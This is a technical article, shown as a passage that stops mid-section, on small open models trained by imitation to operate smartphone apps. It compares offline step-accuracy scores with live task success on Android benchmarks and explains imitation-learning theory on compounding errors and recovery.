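# Small open language models trained by imitation to control smartphones: offline accuracy, live success and error recovery

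## How a small model learns to operate a phone from demonstrations

A phone-control agent is a program that carries out a written request, such as "turn off Wi-Fi" or "add this person to my contacts", by operating a smartphone's ordinary apps through the screen. It taps, types and scrolls, so it can work with apps that offer no programming interface. A language model, or a vision-language model that takes images as well as text, chooses each action. Many research groups use small open models, which have downloadable weights and up to roughly 8 billion parameters. They are usually trained to copy recordings of people doing tasks on phones. These models often predict the next recorded action well, but on a live phone they finish far fewer tasks than their prediction accuracy would suggest, and they recover badly from their own mistakes.

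### The loop

At each step the model takes in the user's goal, the current screen and a record of what it has done so far, and outputs one action. The phone carries out the action, the screen changes, and the model runs again. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fully On-Device GUI Agents with Mobile NPUs*, write one step as

aₜ = π(q, sₜ, hₜ)

Here q is the goal, sₜ the screen at step t, hₜ the history and aₜ the next action. The policy π, the rule that turns the goal, screen and history into an action, is the trained model. The goal stays fixed during a task, but each action changes the screen and history used in the next step, so a wrong tap can alter every later input.

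The model receives the screen as a screenshot, as text, or as both. The text comes from the accessibility tree, Android's description of the elements on screen, with their labels, types and positions. The history is usually a list of earlier actions, because including old screens would make the input very long. For example, the 3-billion-parameter vision-language model in *AppVLM* (Papoudakis, Coste and colleagues, 2025) receives the goal, an annotated screenshot and the five previous actions.

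The menu of actions is short. Li, Bishop and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents*, use a typical one:

- click or long-press an element
- type text into a field
- scroll up, down, left or right
- go back, or go to the home screen
- open a named app
- wait for the screen to update
- finish, and mark the task as successful or infeasible

The model writes its chosen action as a short piece of structured text, such as `{"action_type":"click","x":539,"y":2078}`. The set of available actions varies slightly between projects. Papoudakis and colleagues, for example, left out the Enter key, which their live test environment offers, because it never appears in their training recordings.

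### One demonstration, seven training examples

Take the request "Create a new contact for Sofija Alves. Their number is +17168349367." Suppose a person demonstrates it like this:

1. Open the Contacts app.
2. Tap the button for a new contact.
3. Type "Sofija" into the first-name field.
4. Type "Alves" into the surname field.
5. Type the number into the phone field.
6. Tap Save.
7. Finish.

Each line becomes one training example. The input is the goal, the screen just before the action, and the list of earlier actions. The target is the action itself. In example 4, the screen shows a form that already contains "Sofija", and the target is the command to type "Alves".

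Raw recordings need some processing to reach this form. The tool that Li and colleagues used stored a tap on a field and the typing after it as two actions, so they merged each pair. The recordings had no "finish" action, so they added one to the end of every episode (one recorded attempt at a task). To identify the element each tap had hit, they chose the smallest element in the accessibility tree that contained the touch point. If the tree had no such element, they dropped the example but kept the action in the history of later steps.

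Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the demonstrated actions more probable. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. For an input x and a demonstrated action made of tokens a₁, a₂ and so on, the loss is

L = −Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | x, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)

The model gives each token of the demonstrated action a probability, based on the input and the action's earlier tokens. The loss for an example is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, with the sign flipped. A token with probability 0.99 adds about 0.01 to the loss, one with probability 0.5 adds about 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training lowers the average loss over all the examples.

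A small model learns from demonstrations by behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning to output the action that a demonstrator took in each recorded situation. People who work on language models more often call this supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a broader term for further training a pretrained model on example outputs of any kind.

The loss does not measure whether the contact ends up in the address book. The tap on Save is a short string of tokens, one of seven, and the loss counts it the same way as the tap that opened the form.

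Every training input shows a screen that the demonstrator reached. At step 5 the form contains the right name because a person typed it correctly. If no demonstrator ever put the phone number in the surname field, no example shows how to correct that mistake. Collectors also encourage clean demonstrations. Li and colleagues, for example, told their annotators to avoid actions that the task did not need. The input history notes whether each earlier action worked. Li and colleagues point out that in recorded data this note is most likely "successful", whereas a real system can report that an action failed.

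### Why small open models

Large commercial models can operate a phone from a prompt alone, without demonstrations. The early case against them was that they were slow and expensive. *Lightweight Neural App Control* (Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues, 2024) reported that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o took one to two minutes and cost about a dollar per task, while the paper's own system of small models took roughly three seconds. Papoudakis and colleagues measured 0.91 seconds per action for their 3-billion-parameter model and 4.3 to 15.8 seconds for three GPT-4o agents.

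Those comparisons are old, and large models have changed a great deal since. The privacy argument has held up better, because a remote model must receive the screens it acts on, which can include private messages or a bank balance. A remote model also needs a connection to work.

Running the model on the handset deals with both problems but loses some of the speed. *MobiInfer* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested a 2-billion-parameter and a 4-billion-parameter agent on three Android phones. With standard software for running models, the average benchmark task took the smaller agent 86 seconds and the larger one 137. The paper's own software cut these times to 40 and 57 seconds. Dong and colleagues cut the time per step for a 4-billion-parameter model on a Xiaomi 17 from 24 seconds to under 5, largely by having it choose from a lettered list of possible actions and write much less. A small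 agent can still be slow on a phone. Its main advantage is that everything can stay on the device, and downloadable weights let anyone fine-tune the model and install the result.

### Text or pixels

A text-only model works from the accessibility tree, which gives it the name and exact position of elements such as a Save button without any image processing. The tree can be long. Screens in Li and colleagues' training data average 222 elements, so they kept only those with a text description, plus switches and editable fields. The tree can also be wrong or missing. In *Android in the Wild*, Rawles, Li and colleagues (2023) warned that accessibility data is often poor because most users never rely on it, and that it can leave out web pages shown inside apps.

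A vision-language model receives the screenshot, including icons, colours and layout that a UI tree may lack. But it has to find small targets in an image, and preserving fine detail takes more computation. The model that Papoudakis and colleagues fine-tuned shrinks a 2400×1080 screenshot to 896×896, which keeps the text legible. On the phone that Dong and colleagues used, encoding a screenshot at or near full resolution took more than 80 seconds, so they used 512×512 and lost some of the detail needed for accurate tapping.

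Many agents use both the screenshot and the accessibility tree. Papoudakis and colleagues draw numbered boxes around the clickable elements in the screenshot, and their model answers with a number instead of coordinates. The box positions come from the accessibility tree, so this vision-language agent still needs the tree.

### Two sets of recordings and a live test

Much of the evidence on these models comes from two collections of demonstrations and one live benchmark.

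| | Android in the Wild | AndroidControl | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | Recorded demonstrations | Recorded demonstrations | Live tasks on an emulated phone |
| Size | 715,142 episodes | 15,283 episodes | 116 task templates |
| Distinct instructions | 30,378 | 14,548 | Practically unlimited |
| Apps | 159, plus at least 198 websites | 833 | 20 |
| Screen data | Screenshots | Screenshots and accessibility trees | Screenshots and accessibility trees |
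| Length | 6.5 steps on average | 5.5 steps on average | Limits from 10 to 120 steps |

The size of Android in the Wild is a bit misleading, because about 87% of its episodes (625,542) are tasks in Google's own apps that repeat just 306 instructions. The web-shopping part is far more varied, with 13,473 instructions in 28,061 episodes. Another 26,303 episodes are short clips that annotators picked out of longer recordings and labelled afterwards. Rawles and colleagues stored each tap or scroll as two points, where the finger touches the screen and where it lifts. They supplied no accessibility trees, only text and icons that software had detected in the screenshots.

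Li and colleagues favored variety over volume when they built the AndroidControl collection. Twenty annotators worked on it for a year, using physical phones and apps they chose from 40 categories. They wrote down the overall goal and, before each action, typed a short instruction for that step, such as "set the hours to 6". Researchers can therefore test a model with the goal alone, so that it must work out the next step, or with the step instruction as well, which is much easier. The training set has 13,604 episodes. Separate test sets cover tasks like those in training, unfamiliar tasks, unfamiliar apps, and app categories absent from training.

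*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2025) scores agents on the outcome of each task, whatever route they take, and contains no demonstrations to match. Each task has a small program that prepares the phone, fills in random details and checks the outcome. The contact request is one of the 116 templates, with a new name and number each time. The agent gets 12 steps, about twice what a person needs, and the program then queries the phone's database for the new contact. Other programs check files or system settings, or the screen when no other check will work.

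### Two scores

Step accuracy is the share of recorded steps on which the model's action matches the demonstrator's. Researchers measure it offline, with no phone running. At each step, they give the model the recorded screen and history, compare its action with the demonstrator's, and move on to the next recorded screen whether or not the actions match.

Studies define a match differently. Li and colleagues accept a click anywhere inside the element that the demonstrator clicked, and they treat opening an app by name as equivalent to tapping an element with that name. For Android in the Wild, Rawles and colleagues accept any tap whose distance from the recorded one is at most 14% of the screen. This rule is generous enough that, on a crowded form, a tap on the surname field could pass for a tap on the first-name field just above it.

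Task success rate is the share of tasks that the model completes on a live phone or emulator. In AndroidWorld, a task counts as complete if a program finds the phone in the right final state.

In the contact example, offline accuracy and live success can differ widely. A model could get the first five steps right and then, with the form filled in, output "finish" without tapping Save. Offline, it gets step 6 wrong. The test then presents the next recorded screen, where the demonstrator has already saved the contact, and the model correctly outputs "finish". It scores six out of seven, or 86%. On a live phone, the same model stops with the form unsaved, so Sofija Alves is not in the database and the task success rate is zero.

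A second model might always fill in the phone number first. At step 3 the demonstrator typed the first name, so the model's action is marked wrong. At step 4 the recorded form still has no number in it, so the model tries to enter the number again and is marked wrong again. It scores five out of seven, or 71%. Entering the number first is an uncredited valid action, meaning one that advances the task but that the offline test marks wrong because the demonstrator did something else. On a live phone, this model would enter the number, then the name, tap Save and succeed.

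## What tests on recorded demonstrations show

Most published scores for phone-control models are step accuracies, because measuring them offline requires only stored recordings. Rawles and colleagues chose offline scoring for Android in the Wild because it takes few resources and is repeatable, though they accepted that it would be less accurate than watching an agent work.

### Replaying a recording

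Li and colleagues illustrate AndroidControl with an eleven-action recording whose goal is to set an alarm for every Saturday at 6 am and call it "time to walk". The demonstrator opens the Clock app, goes to the alarm section, taps the add button, then taps 6, AM and OK. The demonstrator then waits for the screen to update, selects Saturday, opens the label field, types the name and taps OK again.

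An offline test shows the model these recorded screens one by one, always with the demonstrator's earlier actions as the history. If the model taps 7 at the fourth step, it gets that step wrong, but the fifth screen still shows the hour set to 6, and the history still lists a successful tap on 6. The mistake therefore doesn't make the fifth step any harder.

Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, built a toolkit that runs this test on five collections of recordings. They point out that the test assumes that the model stays on the demonstrator's path and that a history reconstructed from the recording can stand in for the one the model would have produced.

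### What counts as a match

Step accuracy depends on how strictly the scoring program matches the model's action to the recorded one. The table gives the matching rules for the two main collections of demonstrations and for two small agents, LiMAC (2024) and GUI-JEPA (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2026).

| | Tap | Typed text | Scroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android in the Wild | Within 14% of the screen of the recorded tap, or in the same detected element after its box is enlarged to 240% | No condition stated | Same axis |
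| AndroidControl | Inside the element the demonstrator tapped | Same text | Same direction |
| LiMAC | Inside the element the demonstrator tapped | Overlap of at least 0.5 | Same direction |
| GUI-JEPA | Centre of the chosen element inside the recorded element | Same text after normalisation | Same direction |

The Android in the Wild rule counts scrolling up as a match for scrolling down. LiMAC's text rule measures overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides what two texts share by everything that appears in either. This works for a search box, where a slightly different query usually finds the same thing, but much less well for a phone number.

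The tests also differ in smaller ways. Li and colleagues treat a tap on an on-screen Back button as equivalent to Android's "back" action, while Wang, Jing and colleagues do not. If a recorded tap hit no listed element, the original AndroidControl procedure drops the step, and GUI-JEPA's counts it as an error. Qu and colleagues leave out steps that open an app.

The recordings also add some noise to the scores. Li and colleagues repeat an instruction when it takes more than one action to complete, so "Click on OK option" appears twice in the alarm example, first with a tap on OK and then with the pause. A model that taps OK in response to the second instruction is marked wrong.

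### The first behaviour-cloned agents

The earliest scores are now mainly of historical interest, but they already show a lasting pattern, which is that models are more accurate when they also see previous steps. Rawles and colleagues trained a small four-layer neural network from scratch on Android in the Wild. Its input was the instruction and the text and icons that software had detected on the screen. A version given only the current screen reached a step accuracy of 68.7%. Adding the two previous screens and actions raised this to 73.1%.

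For comparison, PaLM 2, a large Google language model prompted with five worked examples, scored 39.6% on a sample of 288 episodes. The comparison is slightly unfair to PaLM 2, because it could tap only detected elements and a third of the episodes include a tap somewhere else. Counting only the actions it could take, it scored 58%.

The cloned agent was less accurate on unfamiliar material, falling from 73.1% to 63.2% on a version of Android absent from training and to 59.7% on unfamiliar apps and websites. The largest drop was in the part of the collection devoted to Google's own apps, from 75.7% on ordinary test recordings to 48.4% when the instructions had unfamiliar subjects. This part has about 2,000 recordings for each distinct instruction, so an ordinary test recording usually shows a task the agent has already seen many times.

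Christianos and colleagues built LiMAC, a small agent that divides the work between two models. A network with 520 million parameters picks the type of action and, for a tap, the element to tap. If the action is typing text or opening an app, a fine-tuned vision-language model writes the text or names the app. These two types together make up less than 15% of actions.

With Florence2, an 820-million-parameter model, in that role, LiMAC reached 72.2% on Android in the Wild and 63.1% on AndroidControl. Florence2 fine-tuned to do the whole job reached 70.8% and 57.0%. Dividing the work helped the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL much more, raising its score from 51.0% to 70.9% on Android in the Wild and from 52.2% to 62.5% on AndroidControl.

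Christianos and colleagues also scored the parts of an action separately. On AndroidControl, LiMAC chose the right type of action 82.3% of the time. Given that the action was a tap, it chose the right element only 65.4% of the time, so its main weakness was choosing where to tap. The paper leaves error handling and recovery to future work.

### How accuracy grows with more demonstrations

Li and colleagues built AndroidControl partly to find out how many demonstrations a model trained by imitation would need to make acceptably few errors. They fine-tuned PaLM 2S, a proprietary Google model, so the study does not directly measure a small open model. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

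The training sets ranged from 5 episodes to all 13,604. In the table, "familiar" means test recordings drawn from the same distribution as the training data. All figures are step accuracies in percent.

| Training episodes | Goal only: familiar | Goal only: new apps | Goal only: new tasks | Goal only: new app categories | With step instruction: familiar | With step instruction: new apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
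| 5 | 26.9 | 25.7 | 26.4 | 25.1 | 55.7 | 56.9 |
| 100 | 43.3 | 42.4 | 42.5 | 42.1 | 58.6 | 62.7 |
| 1,000 | 57.6 | 51.1 | 51.7 | 50.2 | 72.3 | 71.0 |
| 10,000 | 69.6 | 57.7 | 56.9 | 58.9 | 81.9 | 76.3 |
| 13,604 | 70.8 | 58.5 | 59.6 | 57.4 | 83.2 | 78.5 |

Trained on 5 or 100 episodes, the model does about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar material. As the training set grows, it starts to do better on familiar material. With the full set, the gap is 11 to 13 points when the model is given only the goal, and less than half that when it is also given an instruction for each step. Following an instruction such as "set the hours to 6" is much the same in any clock app, but working out what to do next depends more on knowing the app.

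Accuracy on familiar tasks rises almost exactly in line with the logarithm of the number of episodes, so each tenfold increase in data adds a similar number of points. Li and colleagues used this trend to estimate how much data a reliable agent would need. They assumed that steps succeed or fail independently and that a single error ruins the task. Completing 95% of five-step tasks then requires 99% step accuracy, because

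0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95

By extrapolation, reaching 99% on familiar material would take about 2 million episodes, and reaching it on unfamiliar material would take about 150 million. At the pace of AndroidControl's annotators, collecting 2 million episodes would take about 130 years, and collecting 150 million would take nearly 10,000 years.

The estimate of 150 million episodes is rough at best, because it extends the trend to about 11,000 times the available data. It may be too low. To rise from the full-data result to 99% at that size, accuracy would have to gain about 10 points with each tenfold increase in data. Average accuracy on the three unfamiliar test sets rose by only about 7 points between 1,000 and 10,000 episodes. However, Li and colleagues note that they did not account for recovery from mistakes, and an agent that could recover would need less than 99% accuracy.

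Given only the goal, the fully trained model got every step right in 21.3% of the recorded five-step tasks and 7.6% of the six-step tasks, while its step accuracy on tasks of these lengths was between 64% and 71%.

Qu and colleagues also found the logarithmic trend seen with PaLM 2S when they fine-tuned UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on up to 13,555 recordings from Chinese apps. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for matching the recorded action, gave higher accuracy than supervised fine-tuning on the same amount of data, especially in unfamiliar apps.

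### Small models in 2026

Some current small models do better offline than the fine-tuned PaLM 2S did. The table shows step accuracies on AndroidControl from Qu and colleagues, who ran all the models through the same toolkit. The last row is a much larger model, for comparison.

| Model | Parameters | With step instruction | Goal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct | 4 billion | 72.6% | 58.7% |
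| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 8 billion | 72.2% | 60.0% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 8 billion | 88.6% | 67.9% |
| UI-Venus-Navi-7B | 7 billion | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7 billion | 93.0% | 69.1% |
| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | 7 billion | 94.8% | 78.0% |
| UI-TARS-72B-SFT | 72 billion | 95.1% | 79.4% |

The two Qwen models are general-purpose, and the others are specialised for operating screens. Specialisation matters more than size in these results. UI-TARS-7B-SFT, a supervised fine-tuned model, scores within two points of a version ten times larger. Some of the specialised models did not learn by imitation alone, so the table shows what small models can now score but is only partial evidence of what behaviour cloning achieves.

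Even smaller models can score around 60%. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports 59.8% for ShowUI-2B and 64.3% for MAI-UI-2B, both 2-billion-parameter agents, when given only the goal. It also reports 54.6% for Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, four points below the figure from Qu and colleagues. The discrepancy is larger for UI-Venus-Navi-7B, which scores 75.2% in Wang, Jing and colleagues' paper and 68.6% in the table above. These differences between test set-ups are as large as many of the differences between models, so a ranking compiled from several papers means little.

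The cleanest recent comparison of models trained by behaviour cloning comes from Wang, Jing and colleagues, who scored two models in the same way. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 4,000 AndroidControl episodes. On material similar to its training data, it reached 91.0% with step instructions and 70.9% with the goal alone. GUI-JEPA, with half a billion parameters, reached 84.1% and 61.0%. It was trained on nearly the whole training set, and it scores each available action and picks the highest instead of writing its answer as text.

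Given only the goal, GUI-JEPA was 53.8% accurate over the whole test set. That works out to about 48% on the unfamiliar recordings, 13 points below its score on familiar ones, so the gap that Li and colleagues measured in 2024 remains.

Training data no longer has to come from paid demonstrators. In *T2T Technical Report*, Xie, Fei and colleagues (2026) extracted demonstrations from public video tutorials, using GPT-5.5 to identify the actions. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on about 350,000 of these examples, none from AndroidControl, and its step accuracy on AndroidControl rose. Video tutorials could make the data requirements of the scaling study easier to meet, although, like paid demonstrations, they show people who mostly know what they are doing.

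### Accuracy by type of action

Overall step accuracy mostly measures how well a model predicts clicks. Clicks make up 69.3% of the training actions in Qu and colleagues' Chinese dataset. They are also so common in AndroidControl that Wang, Jing and colleagues gave all other types of action 1.5 times as much weight in training.

Common actions are also the ones that models learn best. Li and colleagues broke down how often their fully trained model recognised each type of action, ignoring details such as where to tap:

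| Recorded action | Type recognised, goal only | Type recognised, with step instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Open an app | 93.3% | 98.5% |
| Click | 88.1% | 93.3% |
| Type text | 76.0% | 84.8% |
| Scroll | 70.9% | 90.4% |
| Wait | 68.6% | 76.0% |
| Back | 64.9% | 93.7% |
| Finish | 38.6% | 67.5% |

The model nearly always predicts "back" correctly when an instruction describes the step. When it has only the goal, it misses about a third of the cases, most often by predicting a click instead. Some of those clicks may land on an on-screen Back button, which would have the same effect, but the main difficulty seems to be identifying when going back is needed. The model does even worse on "finish", for which it predicts a scroll almost as often as the correct action.

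Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FedMobileAgent*, reported worse results for smaller open models such as Qwen2-VL-7B. After fine-tuning on AndroidControl, these models had high accuracy on typing but "extremely low" accuracy on "back" and "home". They attribute this to the small fraction of the training data that these actions make up. Their result and the 64.9% above come from different models, amounts of data and scoring rules, so models do not always fail almost completely on "back", but a model can fail on it without much effect on its overall score.

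A made-up test of 1,000 steps shows how small the effect is. Clicks make up roughly the same share of steps as in the Chinese collection, and the other numbers are invented.

| Action | Steps | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 690 | 621 | 90% |
| Scroll | 100 | 85 | 85% |
| Type text | 90 | 81 | 90% |
| Open an app | 80 | 76 | 95% |
| Wait | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| Back | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| **All** | **1,000** | **880** | **88%** |

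This model scores 88% and almost never goes back when it should. Getting every "back" action right would add 1.9 points to its score, while raising its click accuracy from 90% to 93% would add 2.1 points. A developer who wants a higher overall score therefore has more reason to work on clicks.

Pressing "back" is often the first step in recovering from opening the wrong page. The recordings contain few examples of this use because annotators were told to avoid unnecessary actions. Demonstrators usually go back as a planned part of the task, such as to leave a settings page after changing something. A model that predicts every recorded "back" action correctly might therefore still be unable to use "back" to undo a mistake.

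The start of a task is over-represented in a similar way. AndroidControl's annotators named the app in the instruction unless it was obvious, so opening it requires little more than copying a name. In Android in the Wild, thousands of recordings follow the same instruction, although Rawles and colleagues started each one from a random screen to add variety. They found that their agent usually got the early steps right and made more errors later. An offline test puts the agent back on the demonstrator's path after every step, so earlier mistakes cannot have caused the later ones. The later steps were probably harder because the screens varied more and the choices depended more on the task.

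### Consequences of the model's own actions

An offline test cannot measure the effects of a model's actions, because no phone carries them out. If a model taps 7 in the alarm example on a live phone, the next screen shows the hour set to 7, and the history contains the wrong tap. To finish the task, the model has to notice the error and tap 6. The recording has no such screen, so the offline score cannot be used to tell whether the model would correct the error. Li and colleagues say one limitation of their study is that offline scoring does not reward corrective actions or alternative routes to the goal.

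The score also counts harmless and serious errors the same. Suppose that, once all the alarm settings are filled in, one model taps an empty part of the screen and another taps Cancel. Offline, each has made one error in eleven steps. On a live phone, the first can try again, but the second has to set up the alarm from the beginning.

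## What theory says about errors that build up over a task

Li and colleagues based their estimate of how much data a reliable agent needs on the simplest theory of a long task, in which steps are independent and a single error is fatal. If a model chooses the right action with probability p at each of H steps, its chance of success is

pᴴ

A step accuracy of 73.9% is within the range that specialised small models reach on AndroidControl when given only the goal. A model with that accuracy would complete about 22% of five-step tasks (0.739⁵ ≈ 0.22). A model with 95% step accuracy would complete about 60% of ten-step tasks (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

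Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the task length at which success drops to a chosen level s:

H = ln s / ln p

For a success rate of 50%, this gives a task length of about 2 steps at 73.9% accuracy, 14 steps at 95% and 69 steps at 99%. Going from 95% to 99% makes the feasible tasks five times as long, although the gain looks small in a table of offline scores.

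### Why the formula fails on a phone

As Sinha and colleagues explain, the formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and that the model never corrects itself. Neither assumption holds when a model controls a phone.

Accuracy varies from task to task. Suppose a model gets every step right in half of its tasks and 47.8% of steps right in the other half. Its average step accuracy is 73.9%, but it completes 51% of five-step tasks because its errors are concentrated in tasks that it would have failed anyway. The offline results of Li and colleagues show a milder version of this. Given their model's step accuracy, the formula predicts that it would get every step right in 11% to 18% of five-step recordings, but it did so in 21.3%.

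Accuracy also varies from step to step within a task, which instead lowers the share of tasks completed. If four steps have an accuracy of 90% and the fifth, perhaps a "back" press, has 9.5%, the average is again 73.9%, but the model completes only 6% of the tasks.

Live success can exceed pᴴ because many wrong actions do no lasting harm. For example, AndroidWorld's step limit for adding a contact leaves room for a few wasted taps. An offline estimate of p can also be too low, because it marks some valid actions wrong for differing from the demonstrator's. However, p describes accuracy on the demonstrator's screens, and a model that has made a mistake may be looking at a screen that no demonstrator reached.

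### The cost of a first mistake

Ross and Bagnell (2010) gave the classic analysis of this problem in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Their analysis does not assume that steps are independent. Let e be the model's average error rate on the screens the demonstrator visits, where an error is any action that differs from the demonstrator's. Let R be the largest total reward a task can give. For simplicity, assume the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation.

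1. Until its first mistake, the model sees the same screens as the demonstrator would, so its offline error rate applies.
2. The chance of at least one mistake in H steps is at most the sum of the chances at each step, which is He.
3. A mistake can cost at most the whole reward, R.

The expected loss, compared with the demonstrator, is therefore at most

R × H × e

If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, as when a car earns something for each moment it stays on the road, then R = H and the bound is H²e. This is the well-known result that the reward lost to imitation errors can grow with the square of the horizon. If only the final outcome counts, as in AndroidWorld's phone tasks, then R = 1 and the bound is He, which is linear in the horizon.

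Recent papers on language-model agents still quote the quadratic bound, including *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), on web agents, and *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026). The bound is correct for costs that accumulate at each step, but it overstates the problem for task success. As a fraction of the maximum reward, the loss is at most H × e for both accumulated costs and task success.

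The bound is also quite loose. For ten steps at 95% accuracy, it allows a failure rate of up to 50%, while the independent-steps formula gives 40%. For five steps at 73.9% accuracy, the bound is about 130%, but a failure rate can't exceed 100%. At that accuracy, the bound is informative only for tasks of up to three steps.

The quadratic growth does occur in some problems. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which a model predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. A model that errs 1% of the time when given the correct previous item makes half a mistake on average over 50 items. When it has to rely on its own previous output, the paper's formula gives 9.4 mistakes, because one error makes the following items wrong until another error cancels it.

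Step 3 of the derivation assumes that the model never recovers from an error, so the bound can't explain why a model fails to recover. A model that sometimes recovers will do better than the bound.

The same reasoning gives a minimum for live success. If a model would match every step of 21.3% of recordings, it should complete at least 21.3% of the same tasks live, provided that the phone behaves as it did during recording and the scoring rule accepts only actions with the same effect. Self-induced shift, the change in screens caused by the model's own actions, can stop the model from completing the other 78.7%, but it can't lower success below 21.3%, because the model never leaves the demonstrator's path on the tasks it matches fully. A live score below this minimum must have another cause, such as different apps.

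### Asking the expert about the model's own mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a method called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which adds the model's own situations to its training data:

1. Train a model on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the model and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the training data, train again and repeat.

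In the contact example, the model might type the phone number into the surname field. A person would then label the resulting screen with the right next action, such as clearing the field, to create a training example that clean demonstrations lack.

How much this helps depends on how costly it is to put a mistake right. Suppose that the model takes one wrong action and the expert then takes over for the rest of the task. The recoverability parameter, μ, is the largest reward that such an action could lose. If the model's error rate on its own screens is e′, its expected loss is at most

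μ × H × e′

To see why, suppose the model acts for the first few steps and the expert finishes the task. Moving the handover one step later changes nothing if the model would do the same as the expert at that step, and otherwise the loss is at most μ. Moving the handover from the start of the task to the end takes H such moves, and the model errs on a fraction e′ of them on average.

For a task that rewards only the final outcome, μ is the largest drop that a single mistake can cause in the expert's chance of finishing. Opening the wrong page barely lowers that chance if there are steps to spare, since the expert can press "back". Sending a message to the wrong person may make the task impossible to finish. Because μ is set by the worst possible mistake, a single irreversible action raises it to 1, and the guarantee is no better in form than the one for behaviour cloning. In practice, DAgger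 could still help with mistakes that are easy to undo.

The guarantee also depends on e′ being small. DAgger gives the model the right examples, but the model still has to learn from them.

Demonstrations can sometimes cover the model's mistakes without an expert on call. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) consider demonstrators who occasionally visit every situation the model will reach. If no situation is more than C times as common for the model as for the demonstrators, behaviour cloning loses at most C × μ × H × e. Recordings that include a few errors and corrections are therefore valuable. Clean recordings such as AndroidControl's probably lack many of the screens that follow a mistake, which would make C infinite and the bound uninformative.

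There is some direct evidence that language-model agents drift away from their training data as a task goes on. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) represented agents' trajectories as vectors and found that the gap between student and expert widened during a task. Some of this drift may be harmless, because an agent also moves away from the expert when it solves a problem in a different way.

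### Longer tasks need not be harder to imitate

Behaviour cloning does not necessarily do badly on long tasks, although for years many researchers took this theory to mean that it does and that interactive methods such as DAgger are the cure. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the guarantee for behaviour cloning need not get worse with the horizon if training uses the log loss and the set of policies that the model can represent includes the demonstrator's.

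The log loss is the usual training loss for phone agents, and is L in the formula for behaviour cloning. Summed over a recording, it measures the probability the model assigns to the demonstrator's whole sequence of actions. Training therefore fits complete trajectories, even though it computes the loss one step at a time.

A simplified case shows why the horizon can drop out. Suppose there are M possible policies, one of which is the demonstrator's, and training picks one that matches every step of n recordings. Consider a bad policy that departs from the demonstrator at some point in a fraction q of tasks. The chance that it matches all n recordings is

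(1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 1% and n = 1,000, this is about 0.004%. There are M policies to rule out, so some bad ones could survive by luck. But except with a small probability δ, all the survivors have a q below roughly

ln(M/δ) / n

H does not appear in this expression. On a longer task, a bad policy can make more mistakes on a live phone, but there are also more chances during training to detect that it is bad.

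If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, the full theorem for log loss bounds the expected loss of reward by 8R × ln(2M/δ) / n. For phone tasks, where R = 1, the bound does not depend on the task's length, H. Where every step earns a reward, the bound grows linearly with H instead of quadratically.

This is compatible with the earlier bound, because that bound fixes step accuracy, while Foster and colleagues fix the number of recordings. At a fixed step accuracy, longer tasks still fail more often, so a model with 95% step accuracy will do worse on 20 steps than on 10. With a fixed number of recordings, longer recordings give the model more steps to learn from, so its step accuracy can be higher.

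The result requires the model to use the same weights at every step, which language models do. It also requires the test tasks to come from the same source as the training tasks, so it doesn't cover unfamiliar apps. AndroidControl's annotators won't all have taken the same route through an app, and when demonstrators vary, the general bound on error shrinks only with the square root of the number of recordings. Halving it then takes four times as many recordings instead of twice as many.

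The bound is also of little use for estimating a real phone agent's error. If every possible setting of the weights in a 4-billion-parameter model with 16 bits per parameter counts as a separate policy, AndroidControl's 13,604 training episodes give a bound of about 26 million on the failure rate, which can't exceed 1 anyway. There are more refined ways to measure the size of a model class, but the useful part of the theorem is how the error depends on task length.

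Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training networks to imitate other networks of the same design, which ensured that the imitator could represent the expert. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, they varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps, and the imitator fell no further behind the expert on longer runs. But when the task was to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, the imitator did worse as the sequences got longer. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert's policy becoming more complex with length, and found that the expert's weights did grow. Long phone tasks may be more like the bracket task than the walking task, since the agent has to keep track of what it has already done.

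Interactive training can still help. Foster and colleagues construct a problem in which the expert's first action is very hard to predict but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. Behaviour cloning has to learn the first action, while DAgger can skip it and learn the correction. Phones may be similar. People reach a settings page by many routes, which makes their next tap hard to predict, but pressing "back" is often enough to leave a wrong page.

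### When the model can't represent the demonstrator

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) found in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that error amplification returns when no setting of the model's weights reproduces the demonstrator's policy, a problem known as misspecification.

Their measure of error is the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the trajectories that two policies produce and is zero if they behave identically. They ask how far the trained model is from the demonstrator, compared with the best model in the class:

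trained model's distance ≤ C × best model's distance + sampling error

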